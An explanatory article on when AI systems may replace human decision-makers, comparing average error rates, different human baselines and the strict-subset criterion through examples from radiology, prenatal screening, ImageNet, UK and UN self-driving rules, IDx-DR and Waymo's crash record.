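# When may an AI system replace a human decision-maker? Average error rates and the strict-subset criterion

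## Errors, error rates and the decision to replace a human

An AI system replaces a human decision-maker when it makes decisions that a person used to make, without anyone approving each case. Software already does this for some X-rays, prescriptions and cars. When a hospital, regulator or court has to decide whether to allow the change, it usually starts by checking whether the system makes fewer mistakes than the staff. If it does, one answer is that a lower average error rate is enough to let the system decide alone. A far stricter answer is that the system must make no mistake that the human would have avoided.

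In March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a forum that his system could replace many radiologists with AI at once if it took on the regulatory work (Radiology Business, *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace radiologists with AI*). Two months earlier, Utah had let an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renew certain prescriptions without human oversight. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, the physician and legal scholar Daniel Aaron objects that a renewal is more than a formality, because a patient may mention a headache or a rash and a clinician then has to judge whether the drug caused it. Courts have gone less far. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, about a 2026 lecture by the legal scholar Eric Posner, reports that he pointed to private arbitration as the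 place where AI might decide disputes first.

### Replacement and advice

Most AI systems in hospitals, courts and benefit offices advise a person who still decides. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sets out five levels for medicine: information, advice, actions that the system prepares and a human confirms, delegated action within fixed bounds, and autonomous management that adapts as it goes. Replacement begins at delegated action, where the system acts without a clinician authorising that particular case at the time. Liu and Liu grade each task within its workflow, so one product may advise on one task and replace a person on another.

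Katz's plan shows why the task matters more than the product. He would let AI read screening images first and have radiologists check the ones it marks abnormal. The system would therefore only advise on those scans, but it would fully replace the radiologist on scans it marks normal, where nobody would check for a cancer it missed. According to Fortune (2024), European regulators approved a similar division in 2022, when they allowed Oxipit's software to report on healthy-looking chest X-rays fully automatically.

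An AI system may in effect make a decision that a human signs. The Dutch benefits tool Avola advises caseworkers, who, according to the public register of algorithms, have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how this safeguard can fail when a check against official records goes wrong, the caseworker trusts the output and misses the fault, and an eligible person loses the benefit. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) also warns that human approval can become a "rubber stamp", and notes that some legal rules nevertheless treat fully and partly automated decisions differently. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. In *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, Knowles (2026) reports that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, refused an 83-year-old man an injection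 three times, and that he learned at the third refusal that an AI had decided. According to the patient, no person took part.

The error rates needed to decide whether to replace a human differ from those needed to decide whether to give the human AI advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk-prediction tools in criminal courts, separates how AI compares with a human from how well a human performs with AI advice. A tool may predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions, for instance because they ignore it. In a laboratory study cited in the review, people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm alone (Green and Chen, 2019). The first randomised field trial covered 1,891 cases (Imai et al., 2023; Ben-Michael et al., 2025). Judges who received a risk score followed it 70% of the time,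 yet their rates of wrong predictions did not differ significantly from the control group's. The trial is a poor guide to the effect of a much better tool, since the score on its own misclassified more defendants than the judges did (Ben-Michael et al., 2025).

There are three error rates to compare: the human's, the machine's, and the human's with the machine's advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a formal model of idealised agents to work out when the machine alone does best. If people combined its advice with their own knowledge perfectly, they would always add something, and full automation would never be the best choice. But if they treat the advice as new evidence when it partly repeats what they already know, the machine does better alone once its ability passes a certain level. When human and machine draw on nearly the same information, that level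 is the human's own ability. When they share less, the machine has to be better than the human by some margin, because until then the assisted human outperforms either one alone. Even where an algorithm performs better, law and ethics often require a human to answer for a consequential choice, as *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) observes.

### What counts as an error

An error is a decision that does not match the agreed correct answer or outcome for that case. The correct answer must come from a source other than the decision itself, such as a biopsy, a later event, or a comparison of the facts of a claim with the statute. A false positive is finding something that is not there, and a false negative is missing something that is. In the examples below, "positive" means an obstacle on the road, a disease in the patient, or a claimant's entitlement to the benefit. Severity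 is the amount of harm an error does. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of cases, or by a measure of exposure such as miles driven.

| Term | Driving | Diagnosis | Benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Whether a pedestrian was in the lane | Whether the biopsy found cancer | Whether the claimant met the legal conditions |
| Error | The car turns into a gap that is too short | The reader calls a broken wrist sound | The office applies the wrong income limit and refuses a valid claim |
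| False positive | The car brakes hard for an empty road | The reader reports a tumour in healthy tissue | The office pays someone who does not qualify |
| False negative | The car fails to brake for a cyclist | The reader misses a bleed in the brain | The office refuses someone who qualifies |
| Severity | A scraped bumper or a death | A needless second scan or a late cancer treatment | A small underpayment or a lost home |
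| Error rate | Crashes per million miles | Misread scans per 1,000 scans | Wrong decisions per 100 claims |

Human error rates are not negligible. Knowable Magazine puts the average error rate in reading diagnostic images at 3 to 5%, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide. But a single percentage can mislead, most obviously when the outcome being predicted is rare. If fewer than 5% of people under arrest reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, but it identifies none of the people who will reoffend.

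A typical model produces a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a "yes". Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives, or missed cases, but increases false positives, or false alarms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, and human decision-makers make it too. A strict judge accepts jailing some harmless people, while a lenient one accepts that some of those released will offend. Two decision-makers with the same error rate may therefore make the two kinds of error in quite different proportions.

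Errors also differ in severity. A radiologist who misses ten cancers makes a fifth as many errors as one who orders fifty needless repeat scans, but has probably done far more harm. Many comparisons therefore use expected harm, which is the frequency of each kind of error multiplied by its severity, summed over all kinds. The severity of the same mistake can depend on where it happens. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) gives the example of a robot that grips a sharp object badly. This would scratch most robot arms, but in a sealed box for handling radioactive waste it can breach containment.

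Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin also question when errors should be counted. Suppose someone fails at a task 5% of the time, notices each failure, and fails to recover from 5% of them. The final failure rate is then 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. A benchmark that scores only the first attempt would report 5% for the same person. A fair comparison has to count human and machine errors at the same stage, because a machine that beats a human's first attempt may still do worse than a human who has time to correct mistakes.

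An AI system's error rate can differ from place to place and change over time. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen says in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that the same medical AI may give very different results in different hospitals, and that American hospitals largely do their own checking, which some cannot afford. The head of Britain's medicines regulator told the BBC that AI products keep changing after approval, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. The regulator has published proposals for continuous monitoring and for supervised "L plate" trials before wider use.

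A model's errors also tend to cluster on particular kinds of input. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, gives the hypothetical example of a driverless train whose obstacle detector is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. An engineer can reason about a steel axle with probabilities alone because it breaks more or less at random, but a second copy of a model will fail on the same kinds of input as the first.

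### Decisions without an agreed correct answer

Measuring error rates requires knowing what the right decision was. In criminal sentencing, nobody can know this to the month. Anthony Markarian, who drove for a heroin dealer, pleaded guilty to taking part in the supply of the drug, and the trial judge sentenced him to two and a half years. The prosecution appealed, and the appeal court gave him eight. One of its judges remarked that such sentences made him wonder whether "figures have not just been plucked out of the air". In *Markarian v The Queen* (2005), Australia's highest court set aside the eight-year sentence and sent the case back. A machine that proposed five years would have differed from the trial judge by two and a half years and from the appeal court by three, but neither difference would have measured an error.

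The difficulty comes more from the aims of punishment than from a lack of information. Martin (2014), then Chief Justice of Western Australia, describes these aims in *The Art of Sentencing* as contradictory and without a common scale. For example, a long term may serve deterrence where a short one would serve rehabilitation. His successor Quinlan (2023), in *There is no single correct sentence*, holds that judges must work as if a correct sentence existed, but can never know that they have found it. They can sometimes know that a sentence is wrong, because it is plainly excessive or inadequate. A partial comparison could therefore count how often an appeal court would overturn the machine's sentences and how often it overturns the judges'. This would catch gross mistakes but would not rank sentences within the reasonable range.

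A more accurate forecast is also not enough to justify replacing a judge. A tool may predict reoffending better than a judge does, but at sentencing the judge also weighs retribution and deterrence, which the forecast does not cover. Bail is closer to an ordinary prediction problem, since the defendant either returns to court or does not. Even there, researchers can observe the outcome only for defendants whom the judge released. They have to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done, as Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) did by using the random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges.

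Some legal questions have agreed answers, such as which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. Posner reported an experiment on that question in which AI models applied the rules without mistake, while human judges were inconsistent and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. Results are harder to score in *Judge AI*, where Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, by now an old model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and disregarded how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges were open to sympathy. According to a Washington Post comment in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, this shows either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom. The judges who departed from precedent erred if precedent fixes the correct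 answer, but the model erred if the correct answer leaves room for mercy. The experiment cannot settle which view is right, so anyone comparing error rates has to assume one of them first.

### The 10,000 cases and the five standards

To illustrate the competing standards, suppose a human and a machine separately decide the same 10,000 cases, each of which has an agreed answer. The human gets 500 wrong, a rate of 5%, and the machine gets 100 wrong, a rate of 1%.

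A new error is a case that the machine gets wrong and the human would have got right. A removed error is a case that the human would have got wrong and the machine gets right. A shared error is a case that both get wrong. With error rates of 5% and 1%, anywhere from none to all of the machine's 100 errors could be new. In Knowable Magazine, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of the nodules in chest scans, where radiologists find 90%. He says radiologists would still find some of the 5% that the tool missed. Each of those would be a new error if the tool worked alone.

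Five standards could govern the decision to replace a human with an AI system. In each, "the human" means the person or group used as the baseline.

- Better on average: the machine may replace the human if its overall error rate, or its expected harm, is lower (vehicle safety engineers call this a positive risk balance).
- Better than a careful and competent person: the machine must do better than someone attentive, sober and skilled, and not merely better than the typical person who does the job.
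- Better by a margin: the machine's error rate must be lower than the human's by a stated amount or factor.
- No worse for any group: the machine must do at least as well as the human within each named group of people or type of case.
- A strict subset: every case that the machine gets wrong must be one that the human also gets wrong, and the human must get at least one more wrong.

If all errors count equally, the two error rates are enough to show that the machine in the example meets the average standard. It would also meet a stricter version that allowed at most a fifth of the human's errors. Comparing the machine with a careful and competent person would require that person's error rate. Applying the group-wise standard or the strict-subset criterion requires checking the 10,000 files to see which cases the machine and the human each got wrong.

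## Which human sets the standard

In the example of the 10,000 cases, the human had an error rate of 5%. This could be the average rate for everyone who does the job, or the rate of a typical worker, the best expert or the person the machine would replace. A machine may make fewer errors than the typical worker but more than the best expert, so whether it meets the standard can depend on which human is used for comparison.

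### Average, typical and expert drivers

Suppose 100 drivers each drive a million miles. Ten experts have one crash each, 80 ordinary drivers have two each, and ten very bad drivers, who drink or text at the wheel, have 23 each. That makes 400 crashes, so the mean is four per driver. The median, the figure for the driver in the middle of the ranking, is two. The bad drivers cause more than half of all the crashes and pull the mean up to twice the median. A machine that has three crashes per million miles is therefore better than the average driver but worse than 90 of the 100.

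Real drivers also differ widely. In the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of evidence the British government collected on self-driving cars, respondents noted that men under 24 are four times as likely as drivers aged 25 or older to be killed or seriously injured in a collision.

The mean is the right comparison when the machine replaces everyone, or a representative sample of everyone. If all 100 drivers hand over to the machine, crashes fall from 400 to 300. But if the 90 safer drivers hand over and the ten bad ones keep driving, crashes rise to 500. If only the bad drivers hand over, crashes fall to 200. The mean also has to be calculated per mile rather than per person. If the bad drivers had driven half as far at the same crash rate, the group would have had 285 crashes in 95 million miles, or three per million, and the machine would have been no improvement.

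The median shows whether a typical person would be safer with the machine than driving themselves. It is a poor guide to total harm, because it would still be two even if each of the bad drivers had 50 crashes.

If the standard is the careful and competent driver, we leave out the ten bad drivers. The other 90 average about 1.9 crashes, so the machine does not meet the standard. The main argument for this baseline is that drunk and distracted driving is already illegal, and it seems odd to let a manufacturer benefit from conduct the police are trying to stop. The argument against it is that those drivers are on the road anyway, and a machine that replaced them would prevent many crashes.

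Comparing an AI system with an expert makes sense when an expert would otherwise handle the case. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) cites a system for diagnosing childhood diseases that outperformed junior physicians but did slightly worse than senior ones (Liang et al., 2019). Adopting it would make diagnosis slightly worse at a hospital where senior physicians see every child, but better at a clinic staffed only by juniors. Holding the system to the senior standard at that clinic would deny patients the better diagnosis.

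The last baseline is the individual being replaced. This comparison is the most directly relevant to an employer deciding whether to replace that person, but it requires a long record of the person's decisions and their outcomes. Even then the result is only an estimate, partly because doctors sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings.

### A random forest against 584 doctors

Feng and colleagues made this individual comparison with records from a Chinese programme that offers free health checks to couples planning to have a child. A doctor examines the couple and records whether the pregnancy would be risky, and the programme later records whether the birth was normal. After cleaning, the data covered 1,137,010 couples and 28,716 doctors, and 5.38% of the births were abnormal. The researchers kept the 584 doctors who had each diagnosed more than 300 couples. They trained a random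 forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict abnormal births from information such as test results, age and medical history.

Each doctor's performance was measured by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of abnormal births that the doctor had flagged as risky. The false positive rate is the share of normal births that the doctor had flagged. A doctor has one such pair of rates, while a model has a pair for every threshold at which it could call a pregnancy risky. Plotting all the model's pairs gives its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If a doctor's pair, plotted on the same graph, lies below the curve, the model has some threshold at which it catches more abnormal births without raising more false alarms.

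A doctor's rates come from a few hundred cases, so a point may fall below the curve by chance. The researchers replaced a doctor only if, given the data, a single threshold had at least a 95% probability of matching or beating the doctor's true performance on both rates. The model outperformed 269 of the 584 doctors (46.1%) by this test. The researchers let the model decide for those 269, left the others in place, and scored the result on the 30% of cases they had held back.

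| | Doctors alone | Model replaces 269 doctors |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 22.6% | 33.2% |
| False positive rate | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Abnormal births flagged, per 10,000 couples | 122 of 538 | 179 of 538 |
| False alarms, per 10,000 couples | 1,954 | 1,756 |

The true positive rate rose by 46.6% and the false positive rate fell by 10.1%, both in relative terms. The counts in the table, which are based on the 5.38% rate of abnormal births, show the size of these changes more clearly. The combined system still misses two-thirds of abnormal births.

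The doctors were also a weak baseline. They flagged 22.6% of the pregnancies that went wrong and 20.7% of those that went well, which is little better than flagging a fifth of couples at random. They may have been better than these figures suggest, because the checks take place before pregnancy so that couples can act on what they learn. If a doctor spots a risk and the couple treats it and has a healthy baby, the warning counts as a false alarm in the data.

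The number of doctors replaced depended heavily on the statistical method and the burden of proof. With a more conservative method, Feng and colleagues replaced only 175 doctors. When they reversed the burden of proof, so that the model took over unless a doctor was demonstrably better, only six or seven of the 584 kept their role. The original rule kept any doctor who had not been shown to be worse than the model, and most of the doctors it kept had not been shown to be better either.

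This also affects which doctors are replaced first. The more patients a doctor has seen, the more easily the test can detect that the doctor is worse than the model. Feng and colleagues warn of an implicit bias towards keeping junior doctors, whose records are too short to show that they are worse. Replacement rates also differed by place of work, a difference that a single national error rate would have concealed. The model replaced 51.2% of the doctors who had practised only in township clinics and 39.8% of those who had practised only in county hospitals, which generally have a better reputation.

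Feng and colleagues' test applies the average standard to one doctor at a time. They point out that a doctor who does worse than the model overall may still do better on a particular patient.

### How averaging can make equally good doctors look worse

Many studies compare a model with the average of a group of experts and conclude that the model is better if the average falls below its curve. Feng and colleagues show that the average can fall below the curve even when every expert is exactly as good as the model.

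Suppose a model's true positive rate is the square root of its false positive rate, and two doctors' rates fall exactly on the same curve. The first doctor worries about needless treatment and flags few patients, so she catches 20% of the sick and wrongly flags 4% of the healthy. The second worries about missing a disease, so he catches 80% of the sick but wrongly flags 64% of the healthy. If they see equal numbers of similar patients, their average true positive rate is 50% and their average false positive rate is 34%. At that false positive rate, the model catches 58% of the sick. It appears to beat the doctors by eight percentage points, although neither doctor is worse than the model at telling the sick from the healthy.

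This happens because the curve bends downwards. The point halfway between any two points on such a curve lies below it. By Jensen's inequality, if *g* gives the true positive rate for each false positive rate, the average of *g* over several doctors is lower than *g* of their average false positive rate, unless all the doctors have the same false positive rate. The same effect occurs with machines. When Feng and colleagues replaced every doctor with the random forest, but used a different threshold for each, the combined result fell below the random forest's own curve.

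Replacing the two doctors in the example may still bring some benefit. But if they agreed on one threshold, they would also catch 58% of the sick at the same rate of false alarms. The gap therefore comes from their inconsistency, and a shared guideline could remove it without any machine. The size of this effect in published comparisons is hard to know, but the conditions for it are common. Among the Chinese doctors, some flagged almost everyone and others hardly anyone, and the false positive rate averaged 23.6% with a standard deviation of 23.0 percentage points.

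Comparing doctors one by one avoids most of the problem, provided each doctor applies the same threshold to all patients. If a doctor is more afraid of missing a disease in some patients than in others, her point can fall below the curve even though she judges the risks perfectly. Feng and colleagues had to assume that no doctor did this. As a partial check, they tested whether the doctors who raised the most false alarms also saw the riskiest patients, and found no strong evidence that they did.

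### Two labellers on ImageNet

Image recognition shows how a "human error rate" can rest on one person. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 researchers competed to build programs to sort its images into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015) reports how two people did on the same test. The first practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12% wrong.

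GoogLeNet, the program that won the 2014 competition, got 6.8% of the first labeller's images wrong and 5.8% of the second's. It made more errors than the first labeller and about half as many as the second. Much of the first labeller's difficulty came from telling similar categories apart, such as breeds of dog, and from forgetting that a category was on the list. The test measured patience and practice as well as eyesight, and neither labeller represented people in general.

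The lower figure nevertheless became the human benchmark. In 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper by He and colleagues at Microsoft, reported an error rate of 4.94%, which was 0.16 percentage points below the benchmark, and presented it as the first to surpass human-level performance. The labeller's own rate was measured on 1,500 images and is uncertain by about 1.1 points either way, so the result could not show that the program was better than even that one person. If the second labeller had set the benchmark, GoogLeNet would have passed it a year earlier. Image models have since improved well beyond these scores, but the meaning of any claim that a system has reached "human accuracy" still depends on how many people took the test and how well they had prepared.

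### The careful and competent driver in law

Lawmakers regulating vehicle safety have had to choose explicitly which human sets the standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport minister to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer with these vehicles than without them.

The two aims have different baselines, so a vehicle can meet one without meeting the other. In the example of the 100 drivers, a machine with three crashes per million miles would make the roads safer if it replaced everyone, but it would crash more often than the careful drivers, who have 1.9. A machine with 1.8 crashes would be safer than the careful drivers, but it could still fail to make the roads safer if mostly careful drivers adopted it and then travelled many more miles because travel had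 become so easy.

The government published its draft principles in June 2026, in a consultation paper also titled *Automated vehicles*. The paper recalls three standards that the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies, had considered:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver.

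Everyone who answered the Commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Commissions left the choice of standard to the minister. The previous government then proposed the careful and competent driver, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

The Act would have allowed a higher standard than the careful and competent driver. The Department for Transport decided against one, partly because nobody could define it. When it asked what driving above that level would look like, many answers described things a careful and competent driver already does. The department also feared that rules stricter than other countries' would delay the vehicles and any reduction in crashes they might bring. According to the department's summary, some of the 80 individuals and organisations that had answered its earlier call for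 evidence thought the chosen standard too low. They argued that it implied accepting today's deaths and injuries, and that machines which never tire should do better. Others thought it realistic. One respondent wanted the vehicles compared with all drivers, not just the careful ones.

The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or safety equal to that of the safest drivers. Its objections were mostly practical. British trials are too small to show a statistically significant difference in the near future, crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to let a vehicle on the road.

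The department chose to assess behaviour instead. Its ten draft principles require a vehicle to obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and so on. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible but unproven. An examiner can infer much about a human from an hour's driving, because people who handle ordinary junctions well usually cope with unusual ones. But some respondents warned that automated vehicles may vary less than people and so be consistently wrong in certain situations, which a test could easily miss.

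The tenth principle comes closest to defining the human baseline. Data used to compare a vehicle with human drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances and should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This excludes drunk and speeding drivers from the comparison. The principle does not mention skill, so a sober but clumsy driver would still count. Dutch regulators are considering a much more demanding reading for automated lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver would be someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Two countries using the same phrase may therefore compare machines with different drivers, law-abiding motorists in one and experts in the other.

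The British consultation closed in September 2026. The government must next submit a draft to Parliament for approval. The government expects the wider legal framework to be ready in the second half of 2027.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

The international rules use almost the same words. UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving calls, "as a general concept", for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted it in June 2026 for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. At the same time, the forum adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving, which governments have to put into their own law and which also suits countries outside that arrangement, such as the United States.

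Regulation No. 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News (2026) reported at the time that the new rules would enter into force in about a month. The United Nations (2026) sent the regulation to governments as a draft on 30 July, with six months to object. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement do so. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations, the American representative said her government would publish the draft of the parallel text for public comment, and China's representative described a national regulation that builds on that text with more detailed provisions.

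Neither text defines the careful driver numerically. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the global regulation relies on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, rather than on one measure that every vehicle must reach. That leaves open who decides how good the careful driver is. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed guidance in May 2026 under which the manufacturer would explain how it had determined and applied the standard. The manufacturer could test the vehicle's behaviour or use a reference driver, a simulated attentive human like the one in the older UN Regulation No. 157 on lane keeping. Manufacturers would then have some freedom to choose the human that their product has to match, and the approval authority would need to know enough to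 challenge that choice.

### Fixed targets without a human comparator

A regulator can set a fixed target instead of choosing a human as the standard. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first system of its kind to give a result without a doctor interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes the supporting trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and produced analysable results for 819 of them.

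The trial's two main targets, set in advance, were a sensitivity of 85% (the share of people with the disease whom the system detects) and a specificity of 82.5% (the share of people without it whom the system correctly clears). The system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. No doctor examined the same patients to provide a score to compare with the system's, but trained human graders at a specialist reading centre supplied the correct answers, using more detailed images than the system received.

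A fixed target is the same for every manufacturer, and nobody can meet it by picking weak doctors for comparison. It also avoids the problems of averaging that Feng and colleagues describe. But meeting it doesn't show whether a clinic's patients will be better off. At 87.2%, the system misses about 13 of every 100 people with the disease. A patient who would otherwise have seen an excellent specialist may be worse off with the system, while one who would not have been examined at all has much to gain. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination. The right target depends on which of these patients the system will mostly serve, so whoever sets it still has to consider the human alternative.

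The FDA later cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS in 2022 by a different route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new system is therefore compared with an earlier machine. This is quicker than starting afresh, but if each product may be slightly worse than the one before it, the latest could end up much worse than the first without anyone comparing it with a doctor.

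## The argument that better on average is enough

In the example of the 10,000 cases, the human makes 500 errors and the machine makes 100. Someone who thinks this difference is enough to justify replacing the human can argue as follows:

1. What matters in choosing between the two is how much harm people suffer.
2. The machine causes less harm in total.
3. The harms it causes are no worse in kind than the harms it prevents.
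4. Each year of delay costs the difference.

According to this argument, the machine should replace the human now, even if it makes some new errors. Suppose the human makes 500 errors and the machine makes 100, 60 of which the human also makes. The machine then spares 440 people whom the human would have harmed and harms 40 whom the human would have spared, so 400 fewer people are harmed.

### Harm and prior consent

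People want more from a decision than a good outcome. Someone who loses a benefit may want a hearing, an explanation and an official who takes responsibility for the mistake. A defender of the average standard can count part of this as harm, since an unexplained refusal causes distress and makes an appeal harder. For the rest, the defender can ask how many extra errors people would accept in exchange for a better explanation. Few patients would accept 400 extra wrong diagnoses so that a human could explain each one. This reply works well for driving and medicine, where people mostly want to arrive safely or get well, but less well for courts, which exist partly to provide a fair hearing.

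Adding up harms also seems unfair to the 40 people who suffer new errors, since they gain nothing when 440 strangers avoid errors. The argument from prior consent is meant to answer this objection. Before the decisions, nobody knows whose case will go wrong. If each of the 10,000 people faces a 5% risk of error with the human and a 1% risk with the machine, each has a reason to choose the machine, including the 40 who turn out to be unlucky.

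This argument works only if everyone's risk falls, and a lower average does not guarantee that. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people have a rare condition, and the human makes errors in 5% of their cases, the same rate as for everyone else. The machine makes 80 of its 100 errors on those 1,000 people. Its overall error rate is still 1%, but their risk has risen from 5% to 8%, so anyone who knows she has the condition would have good reason to refuse the machine.

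In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi proposed judging such questions as if one had an equal chance of being anyone affected. A person in that position would still choose the machine, because her own risk would be 1%. But real patients often know which group they are in, so they may not agree to what an impartial person would prefer.

### Positive risk balance

The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) applies the prior-consent argument to crashes that a car can no longer avoid. The commission thought manufacturers could be justified in programming cars to hurt as few people as possible if this lowered the risk to every road user equally, since the programming would then have been in the interest even of those later hurt. It compared the case to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. But the commission refused to conclude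 that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

The same report contains the best-known statement of the average standard for vehicles. Its second rule is that licensing automated vehicles is not justifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission also calls "a positive balance of risks". This condition is necessary, but a vehicle that meets it may still fail for another reason. The third rule comes closer to making the condition sufficient, because risks that technology cannot remove do not count against introducing the vehicles if the balance is positive.

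Some summaries overstate the commission's rules. One from iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, calls automated driving "an ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. The commission wrote only that introducing it "may be" ethically required, and it opposed forcing everyone to use such vehicles merely because they are safer in general. It also put protecting individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations. Its position therefore supports allowing safer automated vehicles on the road, but not the premise that only total harm matters.

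### Statistical and clinical prediction

The claim that machines can make fewer errors than experts is much older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs information about a person mentally, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines the information. Both were used to predict outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formula did at least as well as the expert in nearly every study.

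Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) reached a similar result in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16%. Most of the rest showed little difference. The formulas probably did better partly because they always give the same answer when the facts are the same, which experts often fail to do.

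Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule a formula. The formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema this week, but the expert knows that he has just broken his leg. However, Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that letting experts override the formula when they think a case is an exception tends to reduce accuracy, because they find far more exceptions than there are.

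These studies make it reasonable to expect a well-tested formula to match an expert, but they cannot show that a particular system does so. They also mostly measured accuracy, and a formula that makes fewer errors than an expert may still do more harm if its errors are more severe.

### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence on machines that work without a human comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated page of figures, covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area up to the end of June 2026. Its comparison with human drivers includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

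| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury crashes from front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury crashes with a single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
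| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99% for serious crashes and about 79% to 85% for all injury crashes. These intervals allow only for chance in Waymo's own counts and treat the human figures as exact. The human figures are estimates, so the true uncertainty is larger.

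Front-to-rear crashes fall by much less than other types and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, a human driver probably ran into the back of a Waymo. They still count in full towards expected harm, because an injury is just as severe when the other driver caused it.

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, whose staff led the research, injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections, 92% for pedestrians and 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The pattern has changed little, although the distance has grown almost fivefold.

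### How the human benchmark is adjusted

Comparing all reported crashes would be unfair to Waymo, because the company has had to report even minor scrapes to the federal government, while many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore compares only crashes in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. It takes the human figures from police records of passenger vehicles on similar roads, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

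Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate, because a federal study estimated that 32% of these crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

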